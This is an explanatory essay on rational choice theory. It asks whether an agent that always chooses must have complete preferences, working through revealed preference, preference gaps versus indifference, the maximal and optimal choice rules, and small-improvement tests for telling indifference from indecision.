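# Does always choosing make an agent's preferences complete?

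## Completeness, indifference and revealed preference

A preference is a comparison between two options from an agent's point of view, as when a tenant prefers one flat to another. Most theories of rational choice require an agent's preferences to be *complete*, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Whether real agents meet this condition depends on what a preference is. Some economists equate preferring an option with choosing it. Since an agent facing two options always ends up with one of them, completeness can then seem to hold by definition. Others take a preference to be a judgement or attitude, which an agent may lack even while choosing.

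### Four ways to compare two options

Theorists usually start with *weak preference*. An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≽ y, when it regards x as at least as good as y. Two further attitudes are defined from this one. The agent *strictly prefers* x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. It is *indifferent* between them, written x ∼ y, when x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold.

Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, presents preferences as answers to an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair it asks whether x is at least as good as y, then whether y is at least as good as x, and it accepts only a yes or a no. That allows four patterns of answers:

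| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for x |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for y |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Preference gap |

The double no is a *preference gap*, meaning that the agent weakly prefers neither option to the other. (It is also called a "preferential gap", "indecisiveness" or "incomparability".) Completeness rules out such gaps. Rubinstein's table has only the other three rows, and he acknowledges that this is an assumption. In another version of the questionnaire, where people tick "I prefer x", "I prefer y" or "I am indifferent", he forbids them to reply that the two are incomparable or that they have no opinion.

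Gaps and indifference are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent has no strict preference. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, distinguishes them with a choice between a holiday in Cork and one in Ayr. He may have no feeling about the pair that would help him decide, which would be a gap. Indifference would require a felt relation between Cork and Ayr.

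The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes preference gaps that reflection or better information would resolve in exactly one way, gaps that could be resolved in several ways, and gaps that cannot be resolved. Its example of a gap that may never be resolved is a person who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. One might say that an agent with the first kind of gap had a complete preference all along and had yet to discover it, but that reply is not available for the other two kinds.

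The second standard requirement is *transitivity*, which says that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Neither completeness nor transitivity implies the other. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe a person who compares options by three criteria and prefers the one that most criteria favor. If no criterion ever yields a tie, this person can compare any two options, so the preferences are complete. But they may be cyclic, with x above y, y above z and z above x. The opposite case, preferences that are transitive but incomplete, is the one that matters here.

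### Two agents

Suppose that every option has two scores, say a flat's score for location and its score for size, with higher numbers better. There are three flats:

- a = (6, 2)
- a+ = (7, 3), a slightly better version of a
- b = (2, 6)

The *two-score agent* weakly prefers one option to another only if the first option scores at least as high on both criteria. It strictly prefers the first option if that option also scores higher on at least one criterion, so it ranks a+ above a. It has a gap between a and b because a scores higher on location and b scores higher on size, and it has a gap between a+ and b for the same reason.

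The *summing agent* adds the scores and prefers the higher total. The totals are 8 for a, 10 for a+ and 8 for b, so the agent is indifferent between a and b and strictly prefers a+ to either.

| Pair | Two-score agent | Summing agent |
|---|---|---|
| a+ and a | Prefers a+ | Prefers a+ |
| a and b | Preference gap | Indifferent |
| a+ and b | Preference gap | Prefers a+ |

Both agents follow textbook procedures. Osborne and Rubinstein call the two-score agent's procedure the unanimity rule, and illustrate it with a parent who ranks one alternative above another only when all the children agree. The rule is transitive, because if A matches or beats B on every score, and B matches or beats C on every score, then A also matches or beats C on every score. But it leaves two options unranked when their scores conflict. The summing agent has what Osborne and Rubinstein call a value function, which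 gives each option a single number. Its preferences are both transitive and complete because any two numbers can be ranked.

The same fact about numbers explains why economists who want to describe an agent with a single utility function need completeness. A utility function u represents an agent's preferences when x ≽ y holds exactly if u(x) ≥ u(y). For any such function, either u(a) ≥ u(b) or u(b) ≥ u(a), so the agent would have to weakly prefer one of a and b to the other. The two-score agent doesn't, so no utility function represents its preferences. A single unranked pair is enough to rule one out. *Marginal Utility Matters*, the introduction to a book on economic decision-making, makes the same point about bundles of goods. A utility function would sort every bundle into those at least as good as a given one and those no better than it, leaving none unranked. Conversely, Osborne and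 Rubinstein prove that complete and transitive preferences over finitely many options always have a utility function. They give the number 1 to the worst options, remove them, give 2 to the worst of what remains, and so on. For the summing agent this yields 1 for a and b and 2 for a+, which works as well as 8 and 10 because only the order matters. Representing the two-score agent's preferences takes two functions, one for each score.

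### From preferences to choices

Theorists introduce choice with a *menu*, the set of options open to the agent on some occasion. A *choice function* assigns one option to each menu. Rubinstein treats it, too, as answers to a questionnaire: if you had to choose from this menu, which option would you take? The agent may not answer "either a or b". Most of these choices are hypothetical, and an observer will see at most a few of them.

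A *choice correspondence* gives, for each menu, the set of options the agent would be willing to take. When this set has several members, Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, interpret them as the options the agent chooses under different circumstances that the model leaves out. For instance, someone who takes the first satisfactory item on a list will pick different items when the order changes, and the correspondence includes all of them.

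A set of chosen options is harder to observe than to define. Border suggests asking people to strike out the options they reject and treating the rest as chosen, which works in a laboratory but not with shoppers or voters. Repeated choices are also hard to interpret. If someone eats a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday, they may have chosen all three from one unchanging menu, or made a single choice to vary their meals over the week.

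A choice correspondence can be derived from preferences by selecting either the optimal or the maximal options on each menu. An *optimal* option is one that the agent weakly prefers to every other option on the menu. A *maximal* option is one to which the agent strictly prefers nothing else on the menu. (Osborne and Rubinstein use "maximal" for what is here called optimal.) Border notes that the optimal and maximal options are the same when preferences are complete and transitive. When preferences are incomplete, they can differ. On the menu {a, b}, both options are optimal for the summing agent. For the two-score agent, both are maximal but neither is optimal, so it could not choose from this menu if it had to pick an optimal option.

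So both agents are willing to take either option from {a, b}. The summing agent may pick a or b because they tie. The two-score agent may pick a or b because nothing it cares about settles the matter. Their choice correspondences agree on this menu, and a spectator who sees one of them take a has learned nothing about which agent it is. (Their attitudes to a+ and b do differ, and tests by small improvements make use of that.)

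*Marginal Utility Matters* gives an everyday example of the problem. Jamie and Pat are choosing a film, and each asks the other to decide, claiming to be indifferent. The author suspects that they are instead unable to rank the films, because exact indifference between two bundles would be a coincidence under the textbook assumptions that preferences are continuous and that more of a good is always better. The argument is strongest for finely divisible goods, since ties occur easily with coarse scores like those of a and b.

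### How revealed preference began

The practice of inferring preferences from choices grew out of a long effort to make economics less dependent on psychology. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* traces this effort through three stages. Economists of the 1870s explained demand by quantities of pleasure. By the 1930s and 1940s, economists had given up measuring pleasure and kept only the consumer's mental ranking of options as better or worse. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to explain demand without referring to the mind, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

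Samuelson started from what consumers buy. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase "reveals" the first to be better than the second. His main postulate, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she never also reveals the opposite by buying the second bundle when she could have afforded the first. From this he derived most of what the older theory had said about demand.

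The history in Bossert and Suzumura's *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (2009) includes two details that bear on completeness. First, Samuelson's definition does not allow ties, because buying one affordable bundle rather than another already reveals it as better. He conceded in 1950 that this ruled out some realistic cases. Second, what counts as a menu changed. Samuelson considered only the sets of bundles a consumer can afford at given prices and income. In that setting, the weak axiom did not exclude longer cycles of revealed preference when there were three or more goods. Hendrik Houthakker fixed this in 1950 with a stronger axiom about chains of purchases, and showed that the resulting theory was formally the same as the utility theory it was meant to replace. Bossert and Suzumura remark that, given Samuelson's declared aim, one could regard this as a "pathetic collapse".

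In 1959 Kenneth Arrow greatly simplified the theory by letting the choice function cover every finite menu, whether or not any market would ever offer it. The weak axiom is then enough by itself to guarantee that an agent who always chooses something acts as if picking the optimal options under some complete and transitive preference. Amartya Sen later pointed out that menus of two and three options suffice for the result. Arrow's approach relies on choices that nobody has observed, and it requires the agent to choose something from every pair of options.

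Economists never quite settled what revealed preference implies about the mind. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that revealed preference is a broad programme with several sharply different versions. Samuelson wrote in 1948 that the consumer "reveals his preference pattern—if there is such a consistent pattern". He seems here to be looking for preferences rather than abolishing them.

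### Two readings of "preference"

On the *choice-based reading*, preferring an option is the same as choosing it, or being disposed to choose it. This reading is attractive largely because choices can be observed. Border believes that people really do feel preferences, but he doubts that one can discuss them meaningfully without referring to choice. If neuroscientists announced a measure of his "utility" that failed to predict his choices, he would say they had measured something else.

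On the *evaluative reading*, a preference is a comparative judgement or attitude. It may guide choice, but an agent can also choose without having one. Osborne and Rubinstein adopt this reading at the start of their textbook, where they describe preferences as a mental attitude "outside the context of any choice". People have preferences about the weather, which they cannot affect, and about what they would have done had they lived 3,000 years ago.

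Rubinstein and Salant explain how the two readings fit together in ordinary economics. They distinguish an agent's mental preferences, its choice function, and what they call its behavioral preferences, meaning whatever relation its choices are consistent with maximising. The standard approach assumes that such a relation exists and is identical to the agent's mental preferences. Rubinstein and Salant see no general reason to assume the two are identical, and they give cases where the two differ.

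In one of them, a decision maker receives the files of two candidates, stacked in alphabetical order, and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate, but he ignored the contents and simply likes taking the top file. In a more extreme case, a man has clear desires, but some fault or misplaced rule of thumb makes him choose whatever satisfies them least. His choices are consistent, but the behavioral preference derived from them is the reverse of his mental preference. A third case involves no error. Two players each pick one of two actions, and both would rather coordinate on the first action than on the second. Neither controls what the other does, so neither ever chooses between the two coordinated outcomes within the game, and their choices there don't reveal their shared preference for the first.

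A defender of the choice-based reading can answer some of these objections. The observer of the files described the options wrongly, and he would have learned this from a choice between top file and bottom file. The players might reveal their preference if someone offered them the two outcomes directly. The man who thwarts his own desires is a harder case, because better descriptions and larger menus would only confirm the inverted ranking. For some agents, the distinction between preference and choice may not apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, machines, plants and institutions have no states of mind, so we can speak only of preferences reconstructed from their choices.

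On the evaluative reading, the two agents differ before either has chosen anything, because the summing agent regards a and b as equally good, while the two-score agent has no overall comparison of them. On the choice-based reading, they can differ only in what they choose or are disposed to choose, and each may choose either option from {a, b}.

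## The argument that an agent who always chooses has complete preferences

On the choice-based reading, there is a short argument that every agent has complete preferences. For any two options x and y, it goes like this:

1. An agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when it would be willing to take x from the menu {x, y}.
2. From {x, y}, the agent would be willing to take at least one of the two.
3. Therefore the agent weakly prefers x to y, or y to x, or both.

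By premise 2, the agent would take either x or y. If it would take x, premise 1 gives x ≽ y; if it would take y, premise 1 gives y ≽ x. Its preferences are therefore complete. The philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, calls a choice rule *decisive* when it never leaves the agent with an empty set of choices. He points out that theorists often include this condition in the definition of a choice function. When they do, premise 2 also holds by definition, and completeness follows without any observation of an agent.

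The argument is valid, but it doesn't support transitivity, since complete preferences can still be cyclic. The premises also don't settle which attitude replaces a preference gap. That depends on how an economist records the agent's choices. For example, the two-score agent would accept either a or b. An economist who uses its full choice correspondence will class it as indifferent, because both flats are in the chosen set. An economist who uses a choice function, which records only one option per menu, may find only a and conclude that the agent strictly prefers a. On the evaluative reading, both economists are wrong about the agent's preferences.

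### Three versions of the first premise

Most of the disagreement is about premise 1, which people accept for different reasons.

In the definitional version, premise 1 stipulates what "weakly prefers" means, so no fact about the agent's thoughts could make it false.

The optimising version starts from the evaluative reading and adds the claim that agents only ever choose optimal options. If so, an agent who takes x from {x, y} must regard x as at least as good as y. This makes premise 1 a substantive claim about agents that could be false.

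The frequency version infers preferences from repeated choices. If someone always takes x over y, she strictly prefers x. If she sometimes takes x and sometimes y, or flips a coin, she is indifferent. Every possible record of her choices is all x, all y or a mixture, so no record could count as evidence of a gap in her preferences.

A mixture is poor evidence of indifference, though. Johanna Thoma, who defends the choice-based reading, gives an example in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). Her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were in the house each day. If he describes the options as coffee and tea, and assumes that she acts on stable preferences, he has to call her indifferent. But he also knows that each morning she would have hunted for her chosen drink if he had misplaced it, whereas an indifferent person would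 have switched to the other. She drank coffee for the taste, and tea because she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm.

Thoma's remedy is to describe the options in more detail, so that tea before a meeting and tea on an ordinary day are different options. This works for her case, but the frequency version needs repeated choices between the same two options, and the more detailed the descriptions are, the less often anyone faces the same pair twice.

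Bradley's objection applies even when the pair does recur. If someone takes a banana when an apple is available, we learn that her preferences allowed the banana, but not that they excluded the apple. Preferences can explain why she didn't take some options, but when they permit several, something else has to explain which one she took, such as the framing of the problem, the salience of an option or a social norm. A two-score agent that habitually takes whichever flat it saw first could therefore choose any mixture of a and b, depending on the order of the viewings. It could even choose a every time, which the frequency version would count as a strict preference. Bradley concludes that if an agent's preferences permit more than one choice, we can't legitimately infer that they are complete from the fact that she always chooses.

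### Refusal and delay

Premise 2 seems to have easy counterexamples, because people sometimes refuse to choose. A tenant who has viewed flats a and b may tell the landlord that she needs to think about it. The usual reply is that her menu was really {a, b, wait} and she chose to wait. One can describe anything she does, including nothing, as an option, so the set of chosen options is never empty.

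This rescues premise 2 for the larger menu, but it doesn't help with a and b. If we extend premise 1 to menus of three, her waiting reveals at most that she weakly prefers waiting to a and waiting to b. To compare the two flats we need her choice from {a, b}, a menu she has not faced. A defender can say that if waiting had been impossible, she would have taken one of them. She probably would have. But then the case for completeness rests on a hypothetical choice, in a situation from which we have removed the very response she gave. (Experiments in which people may defer put such responses to use.)

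Waiting is also an odd option, because the tenant who waits may still end up in a or b. If we add "wait" to the menu and she chooses it, we can't tell whether she does so because she expects to learn something, dislikes both flats, or can't compare them.

The move also has a strange consequence for Buridan's ass, the hypothetical donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better. If starving counts as a third option, the ass has revealed that it weakly prefers starvation to hay. Few people would think this describes what the ass wanted, though one can accept it as a way of talking.

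### The case for defining preference by choice

The case for the definitional version depends on what one wants a theory of choice to do. The name "revealed preference theory" covers different things. Lukas Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes a research programme, which came to build tools for deriving utility functions from choice data; a thesis about evidence, that economists should consider only people's choices; and a thesis about what preferences are, that in economics they are only patterns in choice behaviour. Premise 1 needs the thesis about what preferences are, because an economist who accepts only choices as evidence could still hold that this evidence leaves open whether an agent has a gap in their preferences.

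Beck's prime example of people who accept that thesis is Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two Princeton economists. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), their paper, opposes using brain data and other psychological evidence to test economic models. They argue that economists designed these models to explain choices, and that evidence about anything else can neither confirm nor refute them. According to a 2006 commentary on Econlib, their best point is that two fields with different subjects cannot contradict each other.

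This is a real defence of the claim that preferences are complete. Suppose a tenant reports that she couldn't compare the flats and just took one. If "preference" in economics refers only to her choices, her report is no counterexample, because it is about her deliberation. But for the same reason, we can't infer anything about her deliberation from the economist's claim that her preferences are complete.

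Gul and Pesendorfer's view about evidence makes completeness true by definition only if they also accept premise 1 in its exact form and assume that the agent would choose something from every pair. An economist can describe patterns in choice with a relation that leaves some pairs unranked. There is also some doubt about how far economics can restrict itself to evidence from choice. Burkhard Schipper, an economist who replied to them, argues that what they call standard economics already has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

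Thoma gives what is probably the most careful philosophical defence of treating preferences as descriptions of choice. Her main point is that people choose in many ways: out of habit, after long deliberation, on impulse, from a sense of obligation, or by calculating how to get the most of something they value. Researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats, pigeons and non-human primates. If preferences only describe choices, the theory can cover all these cases without first settling what goes on in the chooser's mind, provided the choices are consistent. She does not argue that minds are unobservable or unreal.

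On the evaluative reading, by contrast, completeness is demanding. According to Thoma, defenders of this reading usually take completeness to require that the agent has actively considered every outcome she might ever have to choose between. Daniel Hausman, who holds that preferences are total comparative evaluations, calls this a "remarkable intellectual achievement" in a passage Thoma quotes. Her own example is a tired person making coffee in the morning, who likes the taste of coffee and thinks about little else. She would have made tea before an important meeting, but she has never formed an attitude to the whole outcome of having coffee on a day without a meeting when she isn't running late, and so on. If preferences are conscious judgements, decision theory can at best describe her as having incomplete preferences. Yet she acts intentionally and for a reason, and her choices may well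 be consistent.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used a similar case in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), originally a lecture, but drew the opposite conclusion. He doubted that his audience had picked their chairs by weighing up every vacant seat. Sen thought this counted against the choice-based reading, on which people have preferences even when they haven't finished deliberating. Thoma replies that a choice made after incomplete deliberation can still be intentional and rational, so a theory of choice ought to cover it. Sen and Thoma agree that people can choose without first ranking every option, as the chair cases show, but disagree about whether to call what they then do a "preference".

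A familiar complaint about the choice-based reading is that it makes preferences useless as explanations. In Beck's example, "I chose the vegetarian dish because I preferred it" would mean "I chose the vegetarian dish because I chose it." Thoma answers that an all-things-considered mental preference explains very little anyway. If a child swaps one picture card for another and says she did it because she preferred the new one, we still want to know whether it was prettier or completed a set. The informative explanations mention more general likes and dislikes, and we can infer those from a pattern of choices as well as from a pattern of mental preferences. This seems right about the child, but it helps less with the two-score agent, where we want to know whether any overall comparison was behind the choice.

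Thoma's definition of preference does not commit her to completeness. Roughly, she says that on the behavioural reading, to prefer a to b is to choose a over b, or to be disposed to do so. This defines strict preference, so an agent willing to take either flat has no strict preference between them, and calling the agent indifferent takes a further step. Her argument assumes only that strict preference is transitive and that nobody strictly prefers an option to itself. In the coffee example, she treats varied choices as something other than indifference.

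She cites another defender, Ken Binmore, whose *Rational Decisions* (2008) gives an evolutionary account of how agents could come to choose consistently without consciously weighing anything. Thoma connects this with the risk of exploitation: agents with inconsistent choices may accept a series of trades that leaves them with a sure loss, so even unreflective agents might learn, or evolve, to avoid such choices. This is a reason to expect certain patterns in behaviour. A condition that holds by definition needs no such reason, since evolution could not have produced an agent that failed it. Binmore's account may support consistency, but it doesn't support premise 1.

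All these defenders have to take some of the agent's psychology into account. Beck describes Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. If we record a preference for spoonfuls of wasabi, we will predict Sam's next meal badly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must describe options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs, but argues that they can still treat preference itself as choice. So x and y in premise 1 of the argument about completeness have to be options as the agent understands them.

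Beck also doubts that the choice-based reading is the only way to get the generality Thoma wants. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role, whatever mechanism fills that role, so they too can ignore the details of how people and pigeons decide. If Beck is right, economists can have a broadly applicable theory without premise 1. Functionalists can also say that an agent sometimes chooses without having any state that plays the role of a preference. Thoma replies that the preferences in economic models are too finely specified to play the role of ordinary desires, and Beck disputes her account of that role. Either way, generality is a reason to find the definition convenient, and an economist who finds it inconvenient is not mistaken about agents.

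### Why choosing does not require an optimal option

The optimising version needs a separate reply because it is meant to derive real completeness from real judgements. Its weak point is the assumption that agents only choose optimal options. Bradley sets out what this assumption implies.

He compares two rules. The optimal rule permits an agent to choose all the optimal options on a menu and no others, and the maximal rule does the same for the maximal options. For a finite set of options, Bradley states two results, which he describes as well known:

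- The optimal rule is decisive exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and acyclic.
- The maximal rule is decisive exactly when the agent's preferences are acyclic.

*Acyclic* means that strict preferences never run in a circle. The condition is weaker than transitivity, and completeness is no part of it.

If some options form a circle of strict preferences, a menu can contain only those options. For each one, the agent strictly prefers another option on the menu, so none is maximal. Every optimal option is maximal, so none is optimal either. Under either rule, therefore, the agent can choose from every menu only if its strict preferences are acyclic.

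Now suppose there is no circle. Start with any option on the menu. If the agent strictly prefers another option, move to that one, and repeat. Without circles, you never return to an option you have left, so on a finite menu you must eventually stop. The option where you stop is maximal, so the agent can choose by the maximal rule.

The optimal rule also requires that the agent's preferences have no gaps. If there is even one gap, say between x and y, the agent weakly prefers neither to the other, so the menu {x, y} contains no optimal option and the rule leaves the agent with nothing to choose. If there are no gaps, the agent weakly prefers x to y whenever it does not strictly prefer y to x. The maximal options are then also optimal, so the optimal rule works too.

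The two-score agent, choosing among a = (6, 2), a+ = (7, 3) and b = (2, 6), shows the difference. Neither flat on {a, b} is optimal, because each scores lower than the other on one criterion, but both are maximal. The other menus work in the same way:

| Menu | Optimal options | Maximal options |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | None | a and b |
| {a+, a} | a+ | a+ |
| {a+, b} | None | a+ and b |
| {a+, a, b} | None | a+ and b |

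The agent's strict preferences can't form a cycle, because each step to a strictly preferred flat raises the total of the two scores. So the right-hand column will never be empty as long as the number of flats is finite. The agent always has something to choose, even though its preferences are incomplete.

This is a counterexample to the optimising version. To infer that an agent who chose a regards a as at least as good as b, we have to assume that an agent with a gap could not have chosen. That assumption already excludes any chooser with a gap, so observing a choice adds nothing to it. If agents may take maximal options, they can always choose something and still have any number of gaps.

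A defender could appeal to choice based on reasons instead of choice alone. Thoma quotes Hausman, who doesn't think it irrational to be unable to compare two alternatives, but holds that people in that position cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons. Even if he is right, this does not save the argument, which would now need the premise that agents always choose on the basis of reasons that settle the matter. Observing that agents always choose does not establish that premise. The premise may also be too strong, because the two-score agent has a good reason to take a+ or b rather than a from the last menu in the table, but no reason to take a+ over b.

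Bradley thinks the maximal rule is slightly too permissive. Suppose an agent strictly prefers x to y, is indifferent between y and z, and has a gap between x and z. On the menu {x, y, z}, both x and z are maximal. But the agent ought to reject y because x is available, and z is no better than y, so Bradley would reject z too. His stricter rule, *strong maximality*, excludes an option if the agent strictly prefers something to it, or to anything connected to it by a chain of indifference. He proves that on finite sets this rule is decisive exactly when no circle of weak preferences contains a strict one. That condition, which he names after Kotaro Suzumura, does not imply completeness either. The two rules allow the same options when preferences are transitive, as the two-score agent's are.

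Bradley illustrates the case with a teacher who marks pupils in ranges and treats overlapping ranges as level. Ann has 80–90 in maths and 60–70 in English, Bob has 56–65 and 66–75, and Carol has 75–85 and 55–65. The teacher ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is clearly better at one subject, and she leaves Ann and Carol unranked because their ranges overlap in both. One might have expected her to rank Ann and Carol equally and to leave Bob and Carol unranked, as the two-score agent does with options whose scores conflict. If she did, his two rules would both let her pick either Ann or Carol from the three, and the example would no longer distinguish the rules. Either way, she leaves one pair unranked and can still pick a pupil.

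### Having to choose

An agent may have to choose even if it has not finished judging. Sen called this predicament "decisional inescapability" in his 1997 article *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. He spent much of his career arguing against the idea that an agent who must choose, and does, has made up its mind.

In his example from *Reason and Justice* (2016), terrorists threaten both to destroy the historic city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent only one of these. After thinking as carefully as he can, he can't say that saving Nineveh would be at least as good as saving the people, or the reverse. He does have many other firm views; for instance, he would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. If saving the city and saving the people are both better than everything else he could do, both are maximal, so he has good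 reason to do one of them and can sensibly choose either.

Sen says that Ashraf has left no question unanswered. Ashraf denies that saving the city is at least as good as saving the people, and he also denies the converse. Together, these two denials define a gap in his ranking. Anyone who insists that he must accept one of the two claims needs a reason. Sen rejects the argument that a complete ranking would make decisions easier, because it begs the question and overlooks that a maximal option is enough for a reasoned choice.

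Sen calls Ashraf's gap *assertive* because it is the conclusion of his reasoning. Other gaps are *tentative*, because the agent runs out of time or information before it has finished reasoning. Sen puts Buridan's ass in this group. Very likely one of the haystacks was bigger or tastier, but the ass couldn't tell which. It should still have eaten one, since either was better than starving.

Suppose the ass had gone to the left-hand stack. A believer in the optimising version would infer that it regarded that stack as at least as good as the right-hand one. But the ass was in no position to judge that, because it had no view about which stack was better or whether they were equally good. To choose, it only needed to judge that each was better than nothing. Having to choose guarantees that the set of chosen options is not empty, but not that the agent has compared the members of that set with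 the alternatives.

### What the definition costs

None of this refutes the definitional version of the argument. Bradley's results concern agents whose preferences are distinct from their choices, and Sen's examples describe people who choose without making a judgement. Anyone who uses "weakly prefers" to mean "would be willing to take" can accept all of this and still correctly say that Ashraf's preferences are complete. We have to judge the definition by its drawbacks instead.

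One cost appears as soon as we add the third flat. The two-score agent would take either flat from {a, b} and either from {a+, b}, but only a+ from {a+, a}. By premise 1, it is therefore indifferent between a and b, indifferent between b and a+, and strictly prefers a+ to a. These preferences are complete, but they are no longer transitive, since a ≽ b and b ≽ a+ while a ≽ a+ is false. On the evaluative reading the agent had transitive preferences with gaps. The definition has exchanged a failure of completeness for a failure of transitivity, and the agent still has no utility function. (The test by small improvements relies on this pattern.)

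A defender could reply that this is how the agent behaves, and that economists should classify it as violating transitivity. That is consistent, but it gives a misleading picture of an agent that follows a simple and orderly rule. An economist who wanted to write down a utility function also gains nothing from inferring completeness from the fact that the agent always chooses, because a utility function requires transitivity too.

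Another drawback is that completeness now requires only that an agent be willing to take something from each pair, which matters for whether it is a requirement of rationality. It is also easy to forget that, under Premise 1, saying the tenant who took flat a has complete preferences doesn't imply that she thought a at least as good as b, or that she would regard a swap as no loss. The first claim is about her judgement, and we could infer it from her choice only with the optimising version, which fails. The second is about another choice, and we would have to offer her the swap to find out.

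## Telling indifference from indecision by small improvements

Suppose that the tenant who took flat a would swap it for b, and that she would swap b for a if she had taken b. If she never gives up an option for one she likes less, she has no strict preference between the flats. To find out whether she is indifferent or has a preference gap, we can improve a slightly and offer the swap again. If she was indifferent, even a tiny improvement should make her keep a, but if she couldn't rank the flats, she may still swap a for b.

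The full test has three steps:

1. Find two options, a and b, that the agent will swap in either direction.
2. Find a *sweetening* of a, meaning a small change that makes it strictly better by the agent's own lights. Call the result a+, and check that the agent takes a+ over a and won't swap back.
3. Offer a+ against b several times, sometimes starting the agent with a+ and sometimes with b. If it always ends up with a+, it may have been indifferent between a and b. If it sometimes gives up a+ for b, or keeps b when it could have a+, it had a gap between a and b.

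### Why an improvement must break a tie

If an agent with transitive preferences is indifferent between a and b and strictly prefers a+ to a, then it also strictly prefers a+ to b. Since a+ ≽ a and a ≽ b, transitivity gives a+ ≽ b. This preference is strict because if b ≽ a+ were also true, then a ≽ b and b ≽ a+ would give a ≽ a+, which contradicts the strict preference for a+ over a.

The proof doesn't use completeness, and it works however small the improvement is. Similar reasoning shows that the agent must prefer b to any *soured*, or slightly worsened, version of a. So if a transitive agent does not strictly prefer a+ to b, it is not indifferent between a and b. The swaps in step 1 ruled out a strict preference between a and b, so the agent must have a preferential gap between them.

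The two example agents, choosing among a = (6, 2), a+ = (7, 3) and b = (2, 6), respond as follows:

| The agent has | We offer | Summing agent | Two-score agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | May swap | May swap |
| b | a | May swap | May swap |
| a | a+ | Swaps | Swaps |
| b | a+ | Swaps | May swap or keep b |
| a+ | b | Keeps a+ | May swap or keep a+ |

The two agents differ only when choosing between a+ and b. The two-score agent may still happen to take a+, so a single choice of a+ is weak evidence of indifference. If it decides by tossing a fair coin, the probability that it takes a+ ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. But if it has a fixed habit, such as taking the better location whenever the scores conflict, it will always take a over b and a+ over b, and it will never get past step 1.

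The size of the improvement matters too. Suppose we raise both of a's scores by t. The summing agent prefers the improved flat to b as soon as t is above zero. The two-score agent has a gap until t reaches 4, when the flat becomes (10, 6), which equals b on size and beats it on location. So a big enough sweetening can settle a choice that began with a gap. If the gap is narrow, a small one can be enough. If b were (2, 3), for example, a+ = (7, 3) would settle the choice, and the tester would need a smaller improvement, such as (6.5, 2.5), to find the gap. One sweetening that fails to settle the choice is therefore evidence of a gap, but one that succeeds is only weak evidence of indifference.

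### Savage's bonus

The small-improvement test goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) began by saying that, loosely, a person prefers one act to another if they would choose it when only those two were available. He saw that this was inadequate because someone who regards the acts as equivalent will also choose one of them. He therefore proposed attaching an arbitrarily small bonus to one act, since an indifferent person would presumably choose whichever act carried the bonus. He also considered asking people whether they had chosen haphazardly, but objected strongly because he wanted decisions rather than introspection to determine what someone prefers.

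Savage was trying to separate indifference from strict preference and had little interest in gaps in preferences. He admitted that treating some acts as incomparable might express feelings of indecision that we are reluctant to call indifference. He guessed that this approach would be "a blind alley", but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question.

In *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (2006), the economist Eric Danan later turned Savage's bonus into a theorem. He distinguishes what an agent would select from what it likes, and assumes that it always selects an option it strictly prefers. His two technical assumptions are, roughly, that the agent's tastes vary continuously from one option to the next and that any option can be improved by some tiny change. An observer can then work out the agent's tastes from its selections. If the agent selects a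 over b, but any bonus on b, however small, reverses the choice, the agent was indifferent. If a small enough bonus leaves the choice unchanged, the agent strictly preferred a.

In Danan's example, an agent picks the bundle with the larger total quantity of goods and breaks ties in favor of the one with more of good 1. Similarly, a summing agent that broke ties by location would always take a over b, but would switch if b improved at all, which would show that location was only a tie-breaker.

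Danan assumes that the agent's tastes are complete. If they are not, the bonus can mislead us. The two-score agent with a habit of taking the better location would still take a = (6, 2) after we improved b to (3, 7). By Savage's reasoning, the agent would strictly prefer a, but its preferences actually have a gap between a and b. The test for gaps therefore has to start with swaps in both directions.

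### Careers, eggs and albums

Philosophers use small improvements to argue that completeness can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the argument about preferences from Savage, through a 1958 version that R. Duncan Luce credited to Howard Raiffa, to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. De Sousa imagined a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, yet she doesn't prefer $1,500 to her virtue. He concluded that her virtue and the money are incomparable.

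In 1986, Joseph Raz gave the example of a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. Ruth Chang compares a career in corporate law with one in philosophy, and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. Raz and Chang ask which career is better, not which one somebody prefers. Their examples bear on preferences if people's preferences follow their judgements about what is better.

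Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on incomparability, argues that two things can be "on a par" as well as better, worse or equally good, so she does not conclude that the careers are incomparable. An agent who judged two careers to be on a par would weakly prefer neither, so it would have a preference gap as defined here even though it had compared them. The test can therefore show that an agent has a gap, but not that it has failed to compare the options.

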